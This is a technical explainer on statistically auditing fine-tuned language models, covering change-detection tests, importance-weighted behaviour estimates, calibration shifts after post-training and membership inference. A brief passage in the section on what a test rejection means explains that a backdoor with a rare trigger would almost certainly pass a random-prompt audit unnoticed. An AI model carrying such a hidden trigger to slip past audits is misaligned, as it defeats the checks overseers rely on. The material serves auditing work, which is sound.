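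Because the guarantee covers the whole sequence, the auditor can check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth is high enough. Checking an ordinary p-value this way would raise the false-alarm rate, since each check gives the p-value another chance to fall below 0.05 by luck. Under certain conditions on how well the network learns, the betting test will also eventually detect any difference larger than ε.

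Richter and colleagues first tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models that they had fine-tuned on unsafe answers. With ε set to zero and at most 2,000 prompts, it detected changes in even the least altered models almost 80 per cent of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. Average toxicity rose in all five models. The most toxic model had trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately fine-tuned to refuse less. When ε was set to about 0.0038, the difference that new sampling settings would make, the test flagged all five models every time. It flagged fewer of them as ε approached the actual differences.

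One translation experiment set ε to the amount Llama 3's scores changed when examples were added to the prompt. After 100 prompts, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run. This was an easy case, since Aya is a separate model and its average translation score was 0.30, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.

Choosing ε is harder than these examples suggest because it limits the largest difference that an allowed network could find between the two sets of scores, which has no everyday meaning. The estimated difference for some toxic models also kept rising as the network received more data, so the same ε could be strict in a long audit and lenient in a short one. Because the test compares overall distributions of scores, it can miss a rise in toxicity on some prompts when a fall on others offsets it. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed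 to find backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger) and that nobody has a dependable score for behaviours such as deception.

### Detecting a change from one token

Testing only whether a model changed costs an auditor very little money. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They collected ten replies before a possible change and ten after, averaged each token's log-probability within each group, and took the mean absolute difference between the groups. To get a p-value, they repeatedly shuffled the 20 replies into two random groups and counted how often the difference was at least as large as the original.

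A prompt of "x" works because fine-tuning usually changes the probabilities for almost any input, at least slightly. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models, including some trained for one step on one conversation. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one; guessing would give 0.5. The costs below are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

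| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The method reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was much harder to detect. In one small model, an ordinary step changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as a LoRA step did.

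Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned log-probabilities. An endpoint is one provider's version of a model, available online. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

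Suppose two tokens both have a logit of 10, and a fine-tune raises one of them to 10.01. At a sampling temperature of 1, its probability rises from 0.50 to only 0.5025, and an auditor would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99995, so a few replies are enough to reveal the change because the other token almost never appears. When the top tokens aren't nearly tied, a low temperature hides small changes instead.

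The auditor finds these prompts by sending many short candidates three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one reply. The auditor then records 50 replies to each, and later checks whether the same tokens appear. With two tied tokens and only three new replies, an unchanged model would produce only one of them a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five prompts and averaged the differences between the old and new reply frequencies.

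B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at about $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the best other text-only method at that price. For a single step of fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.87. It found usable prompts on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. A change in the model can break the ties, and the prompts then need replacing. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using a fixed set of ordinary prompts.

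### Noise from hardware and software

Tests this sensitive also respond to changes that training didn't cause. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

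A language model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the graphics chip, the software and the other requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main reason endpoints give different answers to the same request. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two common software packages generally gave repeatable results under fixed conditions, but that processing other requests alongside a prompt usually changed the output for that prompt.

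Even a tiny change in one logit can change the text. *BlockLock* (2026) reports repeated runs of Qwen3-8B on the same prompt, with no random sampling and no other requests in the batch. In one comparison, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens, and the rest of the answer diverged. B3IT depends on this kind of noise. If the logits never varied, the model would always give the same reply at temperature zero, even if two of them were extremely close.

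Kübler and colleagues measured how much noise can affect a benchmark. They ran Llama 3.1 8B a second time, on different chips, on fewer chips and with different software, without changing its weights. Between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. The effect can be larger. *Grounded Inference* (2026) cites work by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

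An auditor with both sets of weights can control most of this variation by running the two models on the same hardware and software, with the prompts grouped the same way. The auditor can also score the reference model several times to see how large a shift noise can produce, and treat smaller shifts between the models as uninformative. An outside auditor can instead choose a null hypothesis that allows for some technical variation. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), one existing test can treat 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model as equivalent.

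### What a rejection means

Rejecting the hypothesis that two models are identical shows only that they differ in some way. An auditor who already knows that a developer fine-tuned the model learns almost nothing from this. Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step on one ordinary conversation. Such a step is unlikely to have made the model noticeably more deceptive or less able to write code, and the auditor couldn't tell from the reply to "x" whether either had happened.

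Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked several providers about earlier alerts, and none confirmed what had happened. In one case, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which probably reflected a superficial change to the tokeniser. B3IT flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. For one of these, a public changelog showed that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. An alert from either method could mean anything from new server software to a new model.

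A behavioural test such as Richter and colleagues' narrows the change down to the behaviour the auditor chose to score. It doesn't identify the prompts responsible or show whether the change matters in use. A small p-value doesn't show that the change matters either, because with enough questions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Kübler and colleagues, for example, detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model.

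Failing to reject the null hypothesis is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a fine-tune adds a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in one in a million prompts. An audit of 4,000 random prompts has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including that phrase, so a behavioural test would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

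## Likelihood ratios as importance weights

A test can show that a fine-tune changed a model without showing which behaviours became more common. An auditor can estimate this with importance sampling, using a set of answers from the reference model. The tuned model only has to compute the probability of each answer, not generate new ones. The auditor then weights each answer by its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model.

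### Reweighting the reference model's answers

Suppose someone asks how to invest their savings, and only three answers are possible:

| Answer | Reference | Tuned | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Ask an adviser | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Put it all into one cryptocurrency | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |

An answer's importance weight, w, is the tuned model's probability for it divided by the reference model's. Out of 1,000 answers from the reference model, about 100 will recommend the cryptocurrency. Each has a weight of four, so together they count as about 400 answers, which matches the tuned model's rate of 40 per cent.

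The same calculation works for any behaviour A. Let P_R be the reference model's probabilities and P_T the tuned model's. The tuned model's rate is the sum of its probabilities over all the answers that show A, and multiplying and dividing each term by P_R(y) gives

P_T(A) = Σ P_T(y) = Σ P_R(y) · w(y), summing over every answer y that shows A

The last expression is an average over the reference model's answers, where each answer contributes w(y) if it shows the behaviour and zero if it doesn't. To estimate it from n sampled answers, the auditor adds up the weights of those that show the behaviour and divides by n. If A includes every possible answer, the rate is 1, so the weights must average 1 over the reference model's answers.

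This saves work when comparing many checkpoints, because someone has to label the reference model's answers only once. Each new checkpoint then needs only a scoring pass.

The denominator has to be the probability with which the sampling software actually chose the answer. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways to get this wrong. For example, top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens and so changes the probabilities of the rest. They also found that running the sampling model at 8-bit precision shifted the log-probability of long answers by a total of 8.9 nats (natural-log units). An error that large multiplies or divides an answer's weight by about 7,000.

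### Log-ratios add up over tokens

A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of its token ratios. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

ln w(y) = Σₜ [ ln P_T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln P_R(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

If a text's three tokens have ratios of 1.1, 0.9 and 2, the text has a weight of 1.98 and a log-ratio of 0.68. Small differences per token compound, so a text of 200 tokens, each 2 per cent less likely under the tuned model, has a weight of 0.018.

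As before, the average log-ratio is KL(P_T ‖ P_R) over the tuned model's own answers and −KL(P_R ‖ P_T) over the reference model's. In the investment example, the log-ratios of the reference model's answers average −0.30. The weights still average exactly 1 because a few large weights offset many small ones.

### Which behaviours grew or shrank

To find out what a fine-tune changed, the auditor sorts the reference model's answers into behaviours and averages the weights within each one. Dividing the earlier identity by P_R(A) shows what this average estimates:

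average of w over reference answers that show A = P_T(A) / P_R(A)

An average of 3 means the behaviour has become three times as common, and an average of 0.5 means it has become half as common. The auditor can calculate this average for dozens of behaviours from the same answers and look first at the behaviours whose averages are furthest from 1.

Unlike fixed-string scoring, this method doesn't require the auditor to guess the wording. In the earlier refusal example, the probability of "I can't help with that" fell from 0.10 to 0.04, while that of all other refusals rose from 0.05 to 0.40. The weights are 0.4 for the first wording and, on average, 8 for the others. Two-thirds of the reference model's refusals use the first wording, so the average weight across its refusals is 2.93, which is the factor by which the total probability of refusal rose, from 0.15 to 0.44.

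If the other refusals all have a weight of 8, averaging the log-ratios instead gives 0.08, which suggests a rise of only 9 per cent. An average log-ratio describes what happened to a typical old refusal. To estimate how often the model now refuses, the auditor has to average the weights before taking any logarithm.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Statisticians developed these weights for cases where the data in a sample are distributed differently from the population. If half the people in a survey are over 60 but only a quarter of the population is, each older person's answers should get a weight of one half. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied this idea to fitting statistical models. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs x changes, while the chance of each outcome y for a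 given input stays the same. The weight for an example is the density of x in the population divided by its density in the sample.

Shimodaira showed that for large samples this weight is the best choice if the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. If the model has the right form, equal weights are better. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between this weight and equal weights.

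Label shift is the reverse assumption, that the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome still produces the same kinds of inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses as its main example an outbreak that makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. A hospital's classifier that normally flags 0.1 per cent of patients suddenly flags 5 per cent. The hospital wants to know the true rate of pneumonia, but nobody has diagnosed the new patients yet.

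Lipton and colleagues recover it from the classifier's known mistakes. Let p be the old distribution, q the new one and ŷ the classifier's prediction. Since each disease looks the same as before, the classifier confuses diseases at the same rates as before, and therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) · q(y) / p(y), or in matrix form μ = C w

The matrix C holds the share of old, labelled cases with each combination of prediction and true label. The vector μ holds the share of new cases that received each prediction. Solving Cw = μ for w gives the factor by which each disease's frequency has changed.

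Suppose the classifier catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other patients. If 10 per cent of the old patients had pneumonia and the classifier flags 30.5 per cent of the new ones, the new pneumonia rate q satisfies 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.305, so q is 30 per cent. The weights are 3 for patients with pneumonia and 0.78 for other patients.

C must be invertible and the old data must include every disease found in the new data, but the classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. If the classifier barely distinguishes two diseases, the estimate becomes very noisy and can give a rare disease a negative weight, which Lipton and colleagues replace with zero.

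### What changes when the model changes

An auditor usually gives both models the same prompts. If x is the prompt and y is the answer, the distribution of x stays fixed and the fine-tune changes P(y | x), which covariate shift assumes is constant. Every prompt therefore has a weight of 1, and the weights can't be used to identify which behaviours changed.

The assumption holds again if x is the prompt and answer together and y is the label that a judge gives them. A judge who can't see which model wrote a refusal should label it the same way regardless. Importance weighting of answers is therefore the correction for covariate shift applied to text. It is also easier than the original problem, because the two models provide both probabilities, whereas researchers usually have to estimate the densities from data.

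Label shift fails for a different reason. It assumes the tuned model words its refusals exactly as the reference model did and changes only how often it refuses, but fine-tuning commonly changes both the wording and the frequency.

Suppose an automatic refusal detector has the same error rates as the pneumonia classifier. The reference model refuses 15 per cent of requests and the tuned model 44 per cent, but the tuned model refuses by politely changing the subject, and the detector catches only 30 per cent of its refusals. The detector flags 0.44 × 0.30 + 0.56 × 0.05 = 16 per cent of the tuned model's answers. Correcting for the old error rates gives (0.16 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 13 per cent. The auditor would report a slight fall in refusals although they had nearly tripled.

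Hand-labelling some of the tuned model's answers and remeasuring the error rates would fix this. Lipton and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no new labels, in which the old examples are reweighted by the estimated w and tested for whether they now resemble the new ones. In the refusal example they wouldn't, because reweighting blunt refusals can't produce polite changes of subject.

### How many answers the weights leave

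The importance-sampling estimate is correct on average, but a few large weights can make it very noisy. Effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. With weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ESS is 16/13.72, or about 1.2, because one answer almost entirely determines the result.

In a large sample from the reference model, ESS as a fraction of n approaches 1/E[w²], since the average weight is 1. A formula for this fraction follows if the log-ratio of a whole answer has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance s². That is a natural first guess for a sum of many token log-ratios. The steps are:

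1. For a Gaussian log-ratio, E[w] = exp(m + s²/2). This must equal 1, so s² = −2m.
2. Likewise E[w²] = exp(2m + 2s²). Substituting s² = −2m gives exp(−2m).
3. The effective fraction is therefore 1/E[w²] = exp(2m).

The mean m is negative, and its magnitude grows in proportion to answer length. The table gives the result for answers of 200 tokens.

| Mean log-ratio per token | Mean per answer | Effective fraction | What 10,000 answers are worth |
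|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −0.2 | 67% | 6,700 |
| −0.005 | −1 | 13.5% | 1,350 |
| −0.02 | −4 | 0.03% | 3 |

In the last row, half of the tuned model's probability is on answers with a log-ratio above 4. Only about 23 of the 10,000 reference answers would reach that level, and they have to represent half of the tuned model's output.

When the weights are nearly even, reweighting can greatly reduce the number of answers an auditor needs to sample. Suppose a fine-tune raises the rate of some behaviour from 10 to 11 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an auditor would need about 14,700 answers from each model to detect this. If every answer that shows the behaviour has a weight of 1.1, about 70 answers from the reference model would be enough, because the auditor compares the models on the same text. But if the weights also vary as much as in the −0.005 row, the number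 rises to about 61,000, and sampling from both models would be better. Reweighting therefore suits short answers and slight fine-tunes, but not reasoning models, where the weight has to cover thousands of tokens of reasoning and the final answer.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL(P_T ‖ P_R)), provided that the log-ratio stays fairly close to its average. This estimate does not use the variance. In the −0.02 row the divergence is 4, which gives about 55 samples, but the log-ratio varies so much there that the true requirement could be several hundred. For 1,000-token answers with the same shift per token, the divergence is 20 and the requirement is about 485 million samples.

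ESS is a more pessimistic measure than KL divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate any measure based on squared weights, while taking logarithms reduces their influence. The variance can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite and the estimate still converges.

Neither measure is easy to check from the sample itself. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. They drew up to a million samples, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. The samples included too few of the results that carry most of the weight, so the weights they did include gave no sign of the error. An ESS calculated from the sample can be misleading for the same reason.

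They suggest instead measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, and trusting the estimate only if this share is small on average, for example below 1 per cent. The auditor can also check that the weights average about 1. If they average 0.7, the sample probably represents only about 70 per cent of the tuned model's probability. Dividing the weights by their sum, a common way to steady the estimate, hides this shortfall.

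### Weight collapse in reinforcement learning

Developers face this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning. To save time, one copy of the model often generates answers while another is trained on them, so the first copy falls several updates behind. Importance weights correct for the difference. The older copy corresponds to the reference model and the newer one to the tuned model, but the two copies are usually only a few training steps apart.

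In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using answers generated by a copy of the model up to ten training steps old. The effective fraction of whole-answer weights declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence between the copies rose sharply and accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same sequence in a smaller model trained on primary-school arithmetic. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) attributes such failures to small token shifts that multiply across an answer, so that a few answers dominate each update.

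Long answers can greatly reduce the effective sample size even without any lag between the copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy being trained. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to use tools, with answers of up to 12,288 tokens, the effective sample size was 0.55 of the actual one with both copies up to date. They note that the software for writing answers never agrees perfectly with the software for training. An auditor who used different software for the two models could therefore lose nearly half the effective sample size even if the fine-tune had changed nothing.

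Li and colleagues tested how well the Gaussian formula predicts the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles using answers from a copy that never updated, and they weighted each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole answer. The effective fraction fell below 50 per cent at step 11, when the mean log-ratio was −0.15 per token. The formula predicts 74 per cent at that log-ratio and doesn't reach 50 per cent until −0.35. The real log-ratios had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, as a few tokens had become much more likely. The fractions in the table above are therefore probably too high for real fine-tunes.

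Over an answer of 200 tokens, a shift of −0.15 per token would give a mean log-ratio of −30 and an effective fraction of about 10⁻²⁶, so developers often settle for token-level weights. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that weighting each token by its own ratio alone leaves a bias. The weight corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which the older copy of the model wrote. Only the product of all the token ratios gives the exact correction for a whole response, according to *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026). An auditor can use token-level weights to see how the tuned model would continue the reference model's text, but not what it would write from the start.

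### What clipping costs

The usual remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which replaces any weight above a cap c with c. This reduces the noise but removes part of the tuned model's probability from the estimate. For a behaviour A, the average loss is

E_R[ max(w − c, 0) · 1_A ]

where 1_A is 1 for answers that show A and 0 for all others.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1 to 2 per cent, so that its weight is 20. Capping the weight at 2 gives an estimate of 0.2 per cent, and capping it at 8 gives 0.8 per cent. Clipping therefore most underestimates the behaviours that grew most, which are the ones the auditor wants to find. The clipped estimate can still serve as a cautious lower bound, because it is never too high on average.

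The total loss depends on how far apart the models are. For a Gaussian log-ratio with a mean of −1 per answer, a formula from Li and colleagues implies that a cap of 2 removes 35 per cent of the tuned model's probability and a cap of 8 removes 10 per cent. With a mean of −4, the same caps remove 78 and 63 per cent.

Huang and colleagues tried capping the weights at 2 and at 8, using weights for whole answers, for single tokens and for a length-adjusted average. They also tried discarding anything above the cap instead of clipping it. Clipping whole-answer weights at 8 delayed failure the longest but didn't reliably prevent it. Discarding whole answers sometimes removed nearly all of them, leaving the model with almost nothing to learn from.

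Li and colleagues capped token weights at 2, and the resulting bias fed back into training. Once enough tokens exceeded the cap, each update pushed the model further from the copy that generated the answers, which made the next set of weights worse. The model ended with 0.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.6 per cent for models trained on their own up-to-date answers. Li and colleagues prevented most of the damage by replacing the old copy with the current model whenever the effective fraction fell below one half. An auditor can likewise sample new answers at that point instead of reweighting old ones.

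### Behaviours the reference model never showed

Importance weighting requires the reference model to give some probability to every answer the tuned model might write. Softmax technically ensures this, because it gives every token a nonzero probability. But an auditor has only a finite sample from the reference model, and answers missing from that sample add nothing to the estimate.

Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour once in a million answers and the tuned model shows it once in a hundred. Each answer that shows the behaviour then has a weight of 10,000. In a sample of 10,000 reference answers, there is a 99 per cent chance that the behaviour never appears, in which case the estimated rate is zero. If it appears once, the estimated rate is 100 per cent. These estimates average out to the correct 1 per cent, but no single audit would give an estimate close to it. The usual checks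 wouldn't reveal the problem when the behaviour is missing from the sample, since the weights of the other answers would average 0.99 and could all be nearly equal.

By Chatterjee and Diaconis's result for rare events, the sample would have to contain roughly exp(KL(P_T,A ‖ P_R)) answers, where P_T,A is the distribution of the tuned model's answers that show A. This is at least 1/P_R(A), or a million answers in this example, however common the behaviour has become in the tuned model.

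Li and colleagues saw this blind spot in practice. They ran their correction method three times on Qwen3-1.7B without replacing the old copy. In two of the runs, accuracy fell below its starting level and the model's answers shrank to about 26 tokens. On text written by the old copy, the next-token divergence from a properly trained model stayed as low as in healthy runs. The change showed up only in text that the new model wrote. In that text, about 90 per cent of the divergence from the starting model came from tokens that the starting model gave a probability below 0.001, up from at most 14 per cent before the collapse.

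An auditor therefore has to sample from the tuned model too. The auditor can take half the answers from each model and treat them all as coming from the average distribution M = (P_R + P_T)/2. Every answer gets two weights, P_R/M for estimating the reference model's rate and P_T/M for estimating the tuned model's. Neither weight can exceed 2, so the effective fraction is always at least one half.

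With 10,000 answers in the example above, about 50 would show the behaviour, nearly all written by the tuned model. If they all have the same likelihood ratio, each gets a weight of 2 when estimating the tuned model's rate and 0.0002 when estimating the reference model's. The estimates are 1 per cent for the tuned model and one in a million for the reference model. Both are correct, even though the reference model probably never showed the behaviour in its 5,000 answers.

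The estimate for the reference model is less reliable if the tuned model expresses the behaviour in unfamiliar words, because a few of the 50 answers could then carry most of the weight. Behaviours that are rare in both models may not appear in the sample at all. To find those, the auditor has to write the text by hand and score it, or generate answers that exaggerate the difference between the two models.

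## When confidence moves but the behaviour does not

An auditor who compares a base model with the chat assistant trained from it will find confidence shifts on almost every prompt. Many of these shifts can share a single cause. Post-training (SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning) often sharpens a model's probabilities on every subject at once, so likely answers become likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

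Sharpening has much the same effect as dividing all the logits by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between any two logits. On a question with two possible answers, it changes a probability of 0.60 to 0.69, 0.90 to 0.99 and 0.30 to 0.16. The more likely answer stays the same, but an auditor who subtracted the two models' log-odds would find a shift on every question except those where the two answers were equally likely.

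Users can notice sharpening, because an answer whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.16 will appear about half as often in sampled text. But sharpening is one general change, a loss of variety, and an auditor who reported it as hundreds of separate changes in disposition would be wrong about nearly all of them.

### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured sharpening by putting 22,267 factual questions to five open models and to the assistants that developers had trained from those models. They took each model's most likely answer and calculated its confidence as the exponential of the average log-probability per token. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95.

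They also calculated expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

| Model | Confident errors, reference | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Calibration error, reference | Calibration error, tuned |
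|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident correct answers also became more common, as one would expect from sharpening. In Qwen3-8B they rose from 1,885 to 5,140. Confident errors rose much faster, from 2.6 per cent of confident answers in the reference model to 26 per cent in the tuned model. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 98.6 per cent were real mistakes rather than faults in the automatic marking.

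The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. In the main comparison, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. A breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising, and gives the Qwen3-8B reference model 92 confident errors, not 50. But every version shows a large increase in confident errors.

### How much of the shift is formatting

A chat template could produce some of this confidence by itself, since it prompts the model to answer like an assistant. To check, Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the questions with and without the template.

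| Model | Reference | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 (25.9×) | 864 (13.7×) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 (35.4×) | 108 (6.0×) |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 (10.0×) | 378 (4.1×) |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the reference models, so the new weights clearly contribute to the increase. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85 per cent in Llama 3 8B, so Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that the weights account for most of it.

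According to the paper's appendix, the reference models' prompts also included an instruction and two worked examples before each question, while the tuned models without a template received only the question. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning, an auditor can score both models on identical text as well as in their usual formats.

### Why post-training sharpens

Tülu 3 is a series of openly documented fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, with a published checkpoint after each stage. Huang and colleagues ran the same questions through every checkpoint.

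| Stage | Confident errors | Entropy of first token | Gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 63 | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 852 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Answer length can't explain the trend, because the answers averaged about three tokens at every stage. Length did distort the results for a similar series built on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT because the model had started to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" pulled its average confidence below 0.95. The model had become more certain of its first token, whose entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98. DPO then cut that entropy to 0.70 and widened the gap between the top two logits from 1.47 to 3.85.

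SFT lowers entropy because each prompt normally comes with one example answer. Raising that answer's probability takes probability from the alternatives, including any that were just as good. The model can still be well calibrated after this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence and that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence.

The evidence on SFT may be mixed because the effect depends on what the model already knew. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B separately on multiple-choice questions it could already answer and on ones it couldn't. When it trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas the two rose together when it trained on unknown questions. Calibration got worse even when known questions made up only a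 fifth of the training data.

DPO widens gaps because its loss has no point at which a gap is wide enough. For one pair of answers the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β · Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here Δ is the better answer's log-ratio minus the worse one's, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss is 0.127 when βΔ is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.002 when it is 6, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further.

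To test whether a widening gap drives confident errors, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the same data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. When they put a ceiling on the gap, confident errors fell slightly over the same passes, from 1,591 to 1,559. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO hardly widened the gaps, and the ceiling made little difference.

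*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called preference collapse. If 70 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, a model that reproduced their preferences would give that answer 70 per cent of the pair's probability. Preference training typically pushes the share well above that. This overconfidence then spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-tuned models tested had calibration errors of 14 to 20 per cent, which further fine-tuning on question-answering data reduced to between 2 and 7 per cent.

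### The squeezing effect

When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the lost probability has to go somewhere. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, showed that most of it goes to whichever answer was already the likeliest, and called this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function. If a training step of size η penalises answer k, then

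- the logit of k falls by η · (1 − p(k))
- the logit of every other answer v rises by η · p(v)

The most likely answer therefore gets the biggest boost. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a training step of size 1 penalises the last. The new probabilities are 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The first answer gained 0.09, almost all of it from the two middle answers, which the step did not target. Penalising the first answer instead would lower it to 0.74 and raise the other three.

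The damage is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also finds. Rejected answers are commonly unlikely because developers often take both answers in a pair from other models or from people. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, where penalising unlikely sequences concentrates probability on the most likely one.

Real models are more complicated than this example because one set of weights produces all the logits. Ren and Sutherland therefore tracked several kinds of answer while training small Pythia and Qwen models. They also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Over eight passes of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The other kinds of answer all became less likely, including the preferred answers that DPO was supposed to promote.

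An auditor who scores fixed strings could easily misread a drop in the probability of a harmful answer after DPO. The training may have made the model safer, or it may have lowered the probability of every answer other than the model's first choice. Scoring harmless answers of similar length and initial probability would help the auditor tell which happened.

### Text the model has seen before

Fine-tuning also raises the probability of text in the training data, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a developer trains a model on news reports about fraud. The model may then assign a much higher probability to a probe passage that describes a scam, but be no more likely to help anyone carry one out.

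The effect extends beyond exact copies of the training answers. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, rephrased versions of a training answer first became slightly more likely, then less likely. An answer learned for one question kept becoming more likely, even as a response to a different question. Strings of random words became less likely throughout.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used familiarity to test whether a given passage was in the fine-tuning data. Their measure, the Error Zone score, looks only at error positions, where the tuned model's most likely token is not the token in the passage. At each of these positions, δ is the log-ratio of the actual token. The score is

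EZ = (sum of the positive δs) / (sum of the sizes of the negative δs)

Suppose a passage has four error positions, with shifts of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Its score is 1.6/0.2, or 8. A passage from outside the training data might have shifts of 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, which give a score of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

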